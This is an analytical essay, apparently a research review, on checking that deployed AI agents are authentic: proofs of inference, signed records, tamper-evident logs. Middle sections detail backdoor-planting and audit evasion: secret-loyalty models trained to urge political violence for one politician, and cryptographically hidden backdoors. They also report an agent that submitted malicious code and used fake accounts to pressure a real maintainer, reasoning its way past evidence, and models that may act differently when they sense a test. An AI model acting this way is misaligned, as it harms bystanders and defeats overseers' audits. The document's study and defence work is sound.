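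The scores therefore reflect how a model is served as much as the model itself. OpenRouter may have sent identical requests for the open models to different hosts. Zhou also cites earlier work in which more than 98% of tokens matched under fixed sampling settings, and a system that reproduced outputs exactly on a fixed type of graphics chip. Operators could probably make replay possible if they wanted to.

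Without that effort, the bound is hard to use because every check must pass. If an honest model fails one check in ten by chance, it has only a 4% chance of passing 30 in a row. The auditor can lower the threshold, but then more substitutes pass. Zhou's best threshold for CharMatch across the nine models was 0.146, which accepts two answers that agree at only 15% of positions. Even at that threshold, the rates of false alarms and missed substitutions add up to about 43%.

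Zhou also planted three kinds of backdoor in each of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Replay detected at least 90% of the altered models in each of 357 configurations, and ten checks were usually enough. But the altered models were easy to detect because their answers had an average CharMatch of only 0.057 with the originals, even lower than the average for unrelated models. A careful attacker would try to keep ordinary answers unchanged, and Zhou accepts that stealthier substitutions might escape detection.

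It may be better to compare the numbers that pass between a model's layers than the text it produces. *TOPLOC* hashes these numbers in a way that tolerates small rounding differences, though the verifier still needs the model's weights. In its tests, this method detected every change to the model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms, across several types of hardware.

### Proving the calculation

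A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for both the special chip and the second copy of the model. The operator first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value (such as the root of a Merkle tree) that fixes them. It then sends a reply with a proof that the committed weights produce that reply from the given input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

Solberg's system, Sable, shows how such a proof works, although it leaves out the zero-knowledge part:

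1. A conversion program rewrites the model to use only whole numbers, so that every step has exactly one correct result.
2. The operator runs this version and commits to all the intermediate values.
3. Equations state how the values must be related, with one for each multiplication, rounding or table lookup.
4. Random numbers, which the operator can't choose, combine this huge set of equations into a few. If any value is wrong, the combined equations almost certainly fail.
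5. The verifier checks the combined equations and some of the committed values.

Sable works modulo the prime p = 2^31 − 2^24 + 1, so numbers wrap around when they reach p, as hours do on a clock. A cheating operator could therefore add p to a result and the equation would still hold. To prevent this, Solberg proves limits on the size of every quantity. For example, a sum of 2^15 products of 8-bit numbers can reach about 2^29, which is safely below p.

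These proofs became much faster in 2026. In March, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for an older system, zkLLM, to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. In April, Bicakci still called proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters "computationally prohibitive". By November, Sable could prove a run of a 32-billion-parameter model in a minute and a half. The same month, Anthropic released FlashProve, which handles a 400-billion-parameter model.

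| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16.15 billion |
| Speed on one graphics processor | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | about 111 tokens per second, in batches of 24 |
| Context length | up to 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Size of a proof | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens | about 18.8 MB |
| What a proof covers | the whole reply, including sampling and where it stops | one token by default |
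| Hides the weights | no | yes |

Solberg estimates that proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. The two figures use different baselines, so they don't show which system is more efficient. With either system, proving the inference behind a single large payment would add little to its cost, but proving every message an agent handles would be too expensive.

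FlashProve's default proof checks only the most likely next token after a window of 1,024 tokens, so each checked token takes about nine seconds of processor time. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. According to Solberg, FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, and a reply still passes verification if someone cuts off the end. An operator could therefore remove the warning at the end of an agent's answer without failing the check.

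Sable covers the whole reply but reveals a little about the weights with each proof. Solberg calculates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so the current version is suitable only for open models.

Neither system requires the customer to trust the hardware, but the customer still has to know that the commitment is to the right model. With an open model, anyone can repeat Sable's conversion and recompute the commitment from the weights that the developer signed. With a closed model, the customer has to rely on the developer, or on an auditor who has seen the weights, to confirm that the commitment corresponds to the signed manifest.

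### The proved model and the served model

Song's main objection to these systems is that companies don't normally run the whole-number model. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chooses a different next token from the original at 13.7% of positions. FlashProve's differed at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. If differences occurred independently at the lowest of these rates, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match completely. An honest operator who served the ordinary model would usually be unable to prove its replies.

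Solberg accepts this and says the operator must serve the whole-number version. On two newer Qwen models, this version scored within 1.7 percentage points of the original on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic. That loss seems tolerable, but a developer would have to repeat its safety tests, since its customers would no longer be using exactly the model it had evaluated.

FlashProve-Next, which Song developed independently of Anthropic, leaves the ordinary model in place and proves only a random sample of its work. The operator records intermediate values while the model runs and commits to them afterwards. A hash that the operator can't control then selects the blocks of computation and the tokens to check. Each selected block must match a recalculation to within the rounding error the hardware normally produces. The commitment covers the hidden prompts and the sampling rule as well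 as the weights, so FlashProve-Next comes closer than Sable or FlashProve to covering an agent's whole configuration.

As with replay, if a share σ of the computation is bad, k random checks all miss it with probability (1 − σ)^k. By default, Song's system guarantees detection only when at least half of the computation, or half of the tokens, is bad. This takes 315 samples, enough to defeat an operator that keeps retrying until it gets a favourable selection. Lowering that threshold to one tenth would take 2,073 samples and 6.6 times as much proving work. Song reports a proof with 315 samples for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with only about 600 million parameters.

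Song chose one half because the usual ways of saving money, such as switching to a smaller model, corrupt most of the computation. That makes sense against a provider trying to save money, but someone who wants to change what an agent does may need to alter very little. FlashProve-Next would catch a replaced system prompt, because every proof checks the committed prompt. But Song doesn't promise to catch an operator who runs the right model and then changes a few tokens of its output. Changing the digits of one account number, for example, would send a purchasing assistant's payment to a different account.

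## The view that an authentic record says little about whether values are good

Suppose every check described so far succeeds. The developer signed the weights, system prompt and values statement, nobody has altered them since, and a proof shows that those weights produced the agent's latest reply. A sceptic can accept all of this and still see no reason to let the agent spend money. The checks compare bytes or verify a calculation, and none tests whether the agent behaves well.

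A valid signature shows who signed which bytes, but the sceptic points out that the signed claims may be false, and that even if they are true, the model may not act on its values statement. The sceptic accepts that the text is unchanged, and perhaps that the signed system is the one running, but denies that this reveals much about whether the weights embody the text or whether the text is good.

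People who build provenance systems mostly agree that an authentic record is little evidence that the values in it are good. NVIDIA warns that signing doesn't prove a skill safe, and Suzuki concedes the same about cryptographic identity. The disagreement is over how much this limitation matters, which depends on how good the available tests are. If evaluators can reliably tell a good model from a bad one, signatures are useful because they ensure that customers get the good one. Otherwise, signatures may only ensure that customers get an unaltered copy of a bad model.

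### Three models with a hidden loyalty

Researchers have now built the kind of model that Banerjee and Aarne worry about most, one that secretly serves someone's interests. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, May 2026) describes the first models deliberately trained to have a narrow secret loyalty, meaning a hidden objective that favours a particular person, the principal, only when a private activation condition holds.

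The principal in their experiment was a politician called A. The activation condition was evidence that the user held extreme views that would help A if acted on. The model was supposed to encourage violence or sabotage on A's behalf with such a user, and to be an ordinary helpful assistant with everyone else. Unlike a typical backdoor, which ties a fixed phrase to a fixed response, this one has no phrase for an auditor to search for, and the harmful reply differs every time.

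Lamerton and Roger started from Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open model, in sizes of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They trained each on 60,237 artificial conversations of three kinds:

- An extreme supporter of A asks for help, and the assistant encourages extreme action.
- A supporter of A without extreme views asks something similar, and the assistant refuses to encourage anything extreme.
- An extreme supporter of a different politician asks for help, and the assistant refuses.

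The training also penalized each model for drifting from its original behaviour in ordinary conversations. The measure of drift was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities two models give to each possible next token. The divergence stayed below 0.006 nats (the natural-logarithm unit) per token. This means the altered model gave a typical token in an ordinary reply roughly 0.6% less probability than the original did, a difference nobody would notice in everyday use.

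The loyalty appeared about equally often at every model size. In 200 new conversations that met the activation condition, the rate was 70.0% for the smallest model, 69.5% for the middle one and 70.0% for the largest. The rate was at most 2.5% when the user supported A without extreme views, and at most 1% when the user was an extremist who supported somebody else.

Much of this precision comes from the refusals in the training data. When Lamerton and Roger trained a 7-billion-parameter model without those refusals, it wrongly encouraged 22% of A's moderate supporters and 19% of other politicians' extreme supporters. An attacker can therefore hide a loyalty better by adding examples of good behaviour, which makes it harder to judge a dataset from a few of its pages.

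### What the auditors found

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models as an outsider without access to the weights might. They used five static methods, whose prompts didn't change in response to the answers. In the first three, they asked the model directly about its loyalties, wrote the beginning of its answer for it, or wrote the beginning of a supposedly private scratchpad. In the other two, they removed the chat format and let the model continue a sentence, or let it write both sides of a conversation. For each method, they ran ten prompts three times each, which gave 30 answers per model.

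They repeated this with auditors who started with different amounts of information. The table gives the best result across all methods and all three models.

| What the auditor knew | Answers that exposed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The same, and what kind of user activates this one | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties, and this one favours A | at most 17% |

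The 17% came from asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly, which exposed the loyalty in five of 30 answers. An auditor needs only one admission and can ask as often as they like, so the low rate is less of a problem than recognizing the admission. Models questioned this way often invent secret loyalties. Lamerton and Roger used another model to flag possible admissions, and when they checked its 106 flags by hand, only 71 were right. They could check because they had planted the loyalty themselves, and they counted an admission only if it named A, the right kind of user and the right behaviour. A real auditor wouldn't know those details in advance.

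The researchers also tried Petri, an automated auditor that adapts to the model's replies over many turns. Its scores didn't reliably separate the altered models from the originals until they gave it both the politician's name and the activation condition. Even then, the altered 1.5-billion-parameter model produced loyal-looking replies in 40% of conversations, while the original, which had no loyalty to anyone, did so in 70%, apparently because small models will encourage extremists of any kind if pushed hard enough.

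An auditor could instead try many names and conditions and compare the results. In a test of the 7-billion-parameter model with all five static methods, 18% of answers exposed the loyalty when the auditor named A and the condition, compared with 4% to 8% for four other politicians. But 100 politicians and 50 conditions make 5,000 combinations, which would take 100,000 conversations at 20 each. Lamerton and Roger call this kind of broad search computationally prohibitive. A large developer could probably run an audit of that size, but the audit would miss the loyalty if the list left out the right name or condition.

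Auditing may work better than the zeros indicate. The loyalty appeared less consistently when Petri played the extremist than in the prepared conversations, so some audits may have failed because there was little loyalty to find. No one inspected the model's weights, either. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier work in which simple probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity) detected backdoored models, and they think such methods might succeed here. A better-funded attacker, however, could make the loyalty more reliable.

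Each of these models could carry a valid signature, alongside a signed values statement forbidding political violence. Attestation and proofs of inference would succeed too. The files are exactly what their maker intended, so there is no tampering after release for these tools to detect.

### Screening the training data

Inspecting the training data worked much better than questioning the models. Lamerton and Roger mixed their poisoned examples with ordinary conversations, reducing them to 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the total, and the loyalty still activated at rates of 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5% respectively. The static audits did even worse than before, exposing the loyalty in at most one answer in 30 when the auditor knew that the model favoured A.

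This dilution was milder than the percentages suggest, because the researchers kept the number of times the model saw a poisoned example at about 48,000 while adding more and more harmless material. The result shows that harmless data doesn't remove the loyalty, but it doesn't show that a handful of poisoned conversations would be enough to create one. By comparison, a simple backdoor with a fixed phrase and response worked every time after fewer than 900 training examples.

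To screen the data, they drew 100 random conversations from each mixture and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to rate from 1 to 5 how concerning each conversation would be as training data. They told it nothing about politicians or loyalties.

| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

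These counts are tiny, and at the lowest share two of the three alarms were false. A sample of 100 from the first mixture should contain about 12 poisoned conversations, so probably fewer than half of them got the top rating. Missing some matters less here than in most screening, because one conversation in which an assistant urges violence on behalf of a named politician is enough to start an investigation. It also gives the auditor the politician's name, which made the difference when they questioned the models.

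The poison in this experiment was blatant, however. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which models picked up traits from data that looked harmless, and they acknowledge that an attacker who used such methods might evade screening entirely. Screening also requires access to the training data, and a customer who downloads an open model usually gets only the weights.

### Backdoors that cryptography protects

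The failed audits might have succeeded with better methods, but a theoretical result suggests that for some backdoors no better method exists. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits, and it sells this service to applicants.

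They define such a backdoor as a pair of procedures. One trains a classifier h̃, which answers 1 or −1, and produces the backdoor key. The other takes any input x and the key, and returns a slightly different input x′ for which

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient procedure without the key can distinguish h̃ from an honestly trained classifier. "Efficient" has its usual meaning in cryptography, that the running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. The strength of the guarantee depends on what the person checking can see.

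Goldwasser and colleagues show how a trainer can plant a backdoor in any model so that testers who can only send inputs and read the answers can't find it. The trainer adds a component that checks each input for a valid digital signature. Ordinary inputs don't contain one, so the model answers them as before. The trainer, who holds the private key, can reverse the answer to an input by hiding a signature in its small details. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, and seeing earlier backdoored inputs doesn't help the tester make a new one. The backdoor is therefore hidden by the same technique that protects a manifest from forgery.

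Most customers of the leading agents are in this position, because they never receive the weights. A larger or cleverer test set would not reveal such a backdoor. Further training by the customer might not remove it either, since Goldwasser and colleagues show that these backdoors can survive further training. The proof doesn't rule out that someone who could inspect the model's inner workings would notice the component that checks signatures.

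Their other construction withstands inspection of everything, including the weights and the training data, but it works for a much narrower class of models. The main example uses random Fourier features, a simple method that passes the data through randomly chosen functions and learns only how to weight the results. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed data and algorithm but picks the "random" numbers in a special way. Telling these numbers from truly random ones would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

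This is a difficult case for anyone who relies on training records. The model would contain the backdoor even though the data matched its hash and the training code was the published code. Even a proof of training data would not reveal the backdoor unless the proof also covered the randomness used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, or that several servers could generate them jointly, in which case only one server would need to be honest. They add that this helps only when the client is buying only computing power, because a client who also depends on the trainer's expertise can't specify the honest procedure in advance.

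The second construction has not been proven for language models, which have many layers and go through several stages of training, so it may still be possible to find a backdoor in an agent by examining its weights. But under the 2022 result, finding nothing in thorough tests doesn't establish that a model has no backdoor, at least when the tester sees only the model's answers and doesn't trust the trainer.

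### Kaneko's result on poisoned labels

An attacker who poisons the training data doesn't get this protection. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (October 2026) proved that if the rule for a trigger enters a model only through the labels of its training examples, a defender can reconstruct the rule. The defender needs the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used. A label here is whatever the attacker attaches to an input, such as a harmful reply to a trigger and a normal reply to anything else.

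The proof turns the attacker's success against them:

1. The attacker chooses a rule V, where V(x) = 1 if input x is a trigger and 0 if it isn't.
2. The attacker labels a sample S of inputs according to V and trains a model on it.
3. For the backdoor to be useful, the model must respond to triggers that weren't in S and ignore most other inputs.
4. A model that does this has learned V from the examples, so the training procedure is itself a method for learning V.
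5. A defender with a similar sample can run the same procedure and get a model that recognizes triggers about as well.

In symbols, the defender's reconstruction is

h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x)

where Train(S) is the model trained on S, and B checks whether the backdoor fires on x. If the attacker's method produces a model that misses a share ε₁ of triggers and fires by mistake on a share ε₀ of other inputs, the reconstruction disagrees with V on at most the larger of these shares. The argument also works in the other direction. If cryptography makes a rule too hard for the defender to learn, it makes the rule too hard for the attacker to teach.

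Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the rule had the form

V(x) = 1 if (w₁x₁ + … + w₁₆x₁₆) mod 1024 ≥ 512

where the weights w were the attacker's secret. In the easy version, one weight was 1 and the rest were 0, so the rule asked only whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers, the attackers' models classified 86% to 94% of new inputs correctly, and the defenders' models 85% to 93%. In the hard version, all the weights were random. Both sides then scored between 48% and 51%, no better than tossing a coin, although the attackers' models had memorized most of their training examples. The secret was equally well kept in both versions, so secrecy alone gave the attacker no advantage.

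Published backdoors that use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as triggers gave similar results. Attackers averaged 86% accuracy and defenders 84% for sentence structure; 79% and 80% for writing style; and 90% and 88% for word statistics. These attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, but this didn't make their rules harder to learn from labelled examples.

Kaneko's proof doesn't contradict Goldwasser and colleagues because it doesn't cover their attackers, who modify the model directly or tamper with the randomness of training. Nor does it cover attackers who choose poisoned inputs to suit a secret key or have the model consult an outside server. Kaneko also cites later work in which researchers built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A dishonest developer can do this and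 would then sign the result, but an outsider who can only plant text on public websites generally can't do it.

Reconstructing a trigger also differs from discovering that a model has one. The theorem assumes the defender already has thousands of representative examples, each correctly labelled as a trigger or not, and Kaneko leaves open how the defender gets them. Testers who attack the model or investigators working after an incident might find some triggers, but an attacker can make triggers so rare that neither group sees more than a few.

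One of Kaneko's experiments illustrates the difficulty. The backdoor fired only if an input contained all of k secret strings, and the defender proposed inputs using Piccolo, an existing tool that searches a model's weights for likely triggers. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the correct labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With ten, most attempts had not succeeded by the limit of 10,000 examples. The defender also had a large advantage, because the search used the exact sentence that the backdoor produced, which an auditor looking for a secret loyalty wouldn't know.

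The training data could also supply examples, and here Kaneko's theorem strengthens the case for provenance. If the developer has kept a complete record of the data, it includes the attacker's poisoned examples. The theorem probably covers the loyalty that Lamerton and Roger studied, since the loyalty entered the models through the replies in their training conversations. An auditor who found one poisoned conversation by screening could look for others like it and use them to work out what activates the loyalty. Nobody seems to have tried this yet, and it would fail against poisoned conversations that look harmless.

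### An attack without tampering

These cases all involve someone who wants the model to misbehave, but a model can also act against its developer's wishes when nobody has corrupted it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave several of them a cybersecurity challenge. The agents had access to the open internet, and AISI had switched off some safety filters to see what the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations.

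*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the worst run, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer was not part of the exercise, and the attack caused no real-world harm.

In its working notes, the model had described the maintainer as a simulated "persona". *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this mistake explained the attack by replaying the episode with simulated tools and no internet connection. On long tasks, an agent's software periodically replaces the full history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, removed its misleading language and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside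 the exercise. They then either let the model continue the task or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even with all 16 it continued the attack, or preparations for it, in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs.

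The model's reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated were often poor. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, it cited a file in the project's folder containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that would let the task continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded finishing tasks too strongly. They didn't have the training details, so their evidence for this cause is indirect. Anthropic found a similar bias in a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software.

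Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently continued the attack in situations where they answered that it would harm real people. The apparent size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

A hash would not have exposed this problem, because neither investigation found evidence of an altered file. A signed evaluation could even have made matters worse. If an evaluator had tested Mythos 5's values by describing the situation and asking whether an attack would be acceptable, the model would often have given the right answer, and the evaluator could honestly have signed a good result. Similarly, a hash-linked log would have preserved the summary that called a real person a persona, and an auditor could have confirmed that nobody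 had changed it.

The replays also have limits, because they took place in simulations, which the models sometimes recognized, and involved cybersecurity challenges, where fake targets are normal. An agent that buys office supplies has less reason to think its suppliers are fake. But the sceptic's argument needs only one clear case in which a genuine model gives good answers and acts badly, and the replays provide one.

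### Tying a test to a hash

Defenders of provenance can accept all this evidence and reply that tests need hashes too. An evaluator tests one copy of a model, while customers use another. Unless something connects the two, even an excellent evaluation is no evidence about the agent a customer is using. To connect them, the evaluator signs the results together with the hash of the tested model, and the customer checks that the deployed model has the same hash, through attestation if the model runs on someone else's server. The Coalition for Secure AI's signed claims about test scores would allow this.

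Another experiment by Järviniemi and colleagues shows how much the exact version can matter. They placed eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and counted the runs in which the agent tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
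| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 have almost the same name, but their rates differ by a factor of about 200. If an operator went back to the older model to fix an unrelated fault, its customers could not easily tell from ordinary replies. Comparing hashes would reveal the change immediately, which is a benefit the sceptic's argument does not refute.

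However, hashing an evaluation's results preserves its weaknesses too. The newer Anthropic models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to recognize that their conduct was being tested, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the newer models are better behaved or better at noticing tests. In 89% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, its reasoning described the tool results as fabricated, so it might act differently when the tools are real. Opus 5.5 had no failures in 300 runs, but that is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1% on challenges like these and doesn't establish a rate for other kinds of work.

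It is also unclear how much of an agent's configuration should have to match the one tested. AISI ran the models with their cybersecurity filters off, whereas the public versions normally have them on. If the hash covers the whole configuration, AISI's results apply to hardly any agent in use. If it covers only the weights, the results apply to any agent with the same weights, but customers have to judge how the prompt, tools and filters would change them. Signing both hashes separately seems best, because a reader can then see what differs. Quantized copies are a harder problem, since they never have the same hash as the model the evaluator tested.

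Defenders also reply that records of training data show auditors where to look. Lamerton and Roger's screening supports this, and so does Kaneko's theorem, since the data may contain the examples that a defender needs. Such records could also help with a case like Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues want researchers with detailed information about training to study why the model reasoned so badly, and a dated record of what the developer rewarded at each stage would be a good place to start. An auditor would still have to recognize the fault. A record of the data alone would not help against a trainer who tampers with the random numbers.

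On balance the sceptics are right about what an authentic record proves, but they tend to underrate what it makes possible. A signature on its own should hardly raise anyone's confidence that an agent's values are good. A good evaluation should raise it, but only if the evaluated model is the one in use. A hash can be used to check this, so its value depends on the quality of the tests. For secret loyalties, the tests that outsiders can run are still poor. An evaluator could truthfully have signed "no hidden loyalty found" for all three of Lamerton and Roger's models. A signed list of the methods used, the number of attempts and the names tried would be more useful. If a poisoned conversation later turned up in the training data, auditors could check whether anyone had tested the model with the name of the politician it mentioned.

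## Whether a log can be trusted when its keeper is the suspect

A signed test result or a record of training data helps an investigator only if nobody has replaced it since it was made. An agent's operator usually keeps its log and holds the key that signs new entries. If the operator is under suspicion, a log with valid hashes and signatures proves little, because the operator can produce a different log that passes the same checks.

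In the earlier example, the purchasing assistant's log records the assistant's creation, a new calendar tool, a revised prompt and some saved notes. The assistant's operator could falsify this log in at least five ways.

| What the operator does | What can expose it | Where the remedy falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites an entry, then rehashes and re-signs the rest | A consistency proof against a checkpoint that an outsider kept | It doesn't cover entries made after that checkpoint |
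| Cuts off the latest entries | An outsider's note of how many entries there were | It misses anything newer than the last count |
| Restores an old backup and carries on from there | The same note, or signing keys that the machine replaces and erases | The operator may have copied the old keys |
| Shows different logs to different readers | Independent witnesses who compare checkpoints | Dishonest witnesses can approve both logs |
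| Never records an event | A signed receipt for each submitted entry | There is no receipt if nobody submitted the entry |

### Codes that only insiders can check

Some logs can't convince an outsider even before anyone tries these tricks. CT Toolkit's *Computational Theseus Toolkit* describes an open-source package that records an agent's conversations in a local file and protects each entry with an HMAC, a short code computed from the entry and a secret key K:

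tag = HMAC(K, entry)

The verifier checks an entry by recomputing its tag with the same K. CT Toolkit's *Provenance & Compliance* says that companies can use the log to prove to regulators that an agent has kept a "consistent identity since day one".

An HMAC can't show a regulator that a company has left its own log unaltered, because the same secret key, K, is used to create and check the tags. A regulator without K can't check any entry and has to take the company's word that the check passed. If the company hands over K, the regulator can run the check, but the company had K all along and could have rewritten the log with fresh tags. The regulator could now forge entries too, so the company could blame it for any entry that looked bad. The documentation calls the tag a signature, but a digital signature lets outsiders check an entry without being able to create one.

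Yavuz, Ning and Reiter reject shared-key logs for public auditing for this reason. An HMAC chain can still help a company detect edits to the file by an intruder who doesn't know K, but it doesn't help when the company is the suspect. Even a perfect log of this kind would show which conversations the company recorded, but it wouldn't show that the agent's identity never changed.

### Keys that the machine erases

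A machine can limit what a thief gains from its key by changing the key after every entry. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gave the standard method. The machine starts with a secret key A_0 and shares it with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry j, it computes

Z_j = MAC(A_j, Y_j)
A_{j+1} = H(A_j)

where Y_j is the latest hash in the chain, MAC is a keyed code such as an HMAC, and H is a hash function. It then erases A_j. An intruder who breaks in after entry 100 finds A_101 and can't run H backwards to get the earlier keys, so any change to the first 100 entries will fail when the trusted machine recomputes the codes from A_0.

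Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that their scheme cannot protect entries written after a break-in, because the intruder then controls what the machine writes. They also acknowledged that deleted entries are discovered only when the machine next contacts the trusted machine. In a 2006 email reproduced in Travis H.'s *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), Kelsey added that such logs only work if the machine is trustworthy when it writes them. This is a serious problem if the operator is the suspect, because the operator was running the machine on the first day and may have kept a copy of A_0.

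The method had gaps even against intruders. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, pointed out that an intruder can still cut entries off the end of an open log, because the trusted machine has no record of how many there should be. They also found a way to deceive an auditor for a time. Suppose the logging machine last uploaded its log at entry 40 and an intruder breaks in at entry 60. The intruder rewrites entries 41 to 59, recomputes the hash chain and writes valid codes from entry 60 onwards. If the auditor asks the trusted machine to check only the newest code, it passes. The trusted machine detects the fraud when it receives the whole log and checks every code.

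Ma and Tsudik's remedy is to combine each new signature into a single running signature for the whole log and erase the separate ones. An intruder can't drop the last entry without removing its signature from the running one, and that is computationally infeasible. But the intruder can still discard everything and start a new log, and an operator that saved last month's log, key and running signature can restore all three. An outside party has to keep a checkpoint to detect this.

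*Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes a package by Brian Kuan that logs an agent's actions and can have an outside witness keep the checkpoints. Kuan accepts that a witness run by the vendor proves nothing to the vendor's customers. He hopes to fund the project by selling a witness service.

### Certificate Transparency as the model

Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, shows how outsiders can watch a log's keeper on a large scale. A certificate authority submits a certificate to a log and gets back a signed timestamp, which serves as a promise to include it. Browsers can refuse certificates that lack these timestamps. Website owners search the logs for certificates they never requested. Anyone who has seen a timestamp can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log, and if the keeper can't supply it, the signed timestamp is evidence that the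 keeper broke its promise.

Laurie and colleagues concede that a keeper can evade these checks by showing different versions of the log to different people, and that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party. Consistency proofs don't help here. Suppose an agent's log has 100 entries and the keeper writes a different entry 101 for each of two readers. Both versions can grow normally for years, and each reader will get valid proofs that nothing has changed. The readers will discover the fork only if they compare their versions.

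Google's Chrome browser deals with this partly by relying on more than one log. On 2 May 2020, attackers used a flaw in server management software to reach a log run by the certificate company DigiCert. *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability* (Rowley, 2020) reported that the attackers had gained access to the log's signing key, apparently without noticing. It recommended distrusting everything after 17:00:02 that day, when DigiCert last knew the log to be sound. *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* (O'Brien, 2020) explained that Chrome can't tell whether a log's misbehaviour is accidental or deliberate, so its policy already required timestamps from more than one log.

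Chrome also monitors the logs with a program that checks almost continuously for missing certificates and inconsistent trees, and its security engineers aim to respond to incidents within 24 hours (Acer, 2025, *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*). Chrome can retire a log that fails, as it did with another DigiCert log in July 2025 after what *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* (Ibarra Lopez, 2025) called unrecoverable errors. DigiCert began logging all its public website certificates in June 2026 because Chrome's rules require it.

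Enforcement will be the hardest part of the model to copy for agents. The mathematics carries over easily, but an operator that keeps no public log, or a bad one, loses very little because no program as widely used as Chrome refuses to deal with its agent.

### The August 2026 draft on agent records

The 1F916 Protocol Project's *The Agent Record* (2026) adapts Certificate Transparency to agents. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards. This individual submission is dated 12 August 2026, had no IETF sponsor as of early September, and expires on 13 February 2027 unless someone updates it.

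In this design, a separate service called the registry keeps each agent's log, and nobody has to trust the registry. The log records events such as a new signing key or the hash of the agent's saved notes. When the agent next starts, it can hash the notes again to check whether anyone has altered them. In the project's own deployment, the registry signs a checkpoint every five minutes containing the log's size, its Merkle root and the time. Anyone can download the checkpoints, along with proofs that an entry is in the log and that the log has only been appended to.

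Independent witnesses then do the following:

1. They fetch the latest checkpoint and verify the registry's signature, using a key they didn't get from the same download.
2. They verify a consistency proof between this checkpoint and the last one they saw.
3. They countersign the log's size and root.
4. They publish the countersignature somewhere the registry can't write.

If the registry rewrites an old entry, cuts off the end of the log or restores a backup, it can't produce a valid consistency proof, and the witnesses will refuse to sign. An entry is vulnerable only until the witnesses sign the next checkpoint, normally about five minutes later. But the countersignature doesn't cover the time, so anyone who needs to prove a date must also rely on the registry's clock or on a record of when the witness published.

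The project overstates the protection in saying that a rewrite is detectable unless every witness colludes and the Merkle arithmetic also verifies, "which it cannot". Colluding witnesses could skip the arithmetic and countersign a rewritten log. A reader who had kept an old checkpoint would notice, but a new customer would have no earlier checkpoint to compare with the log.

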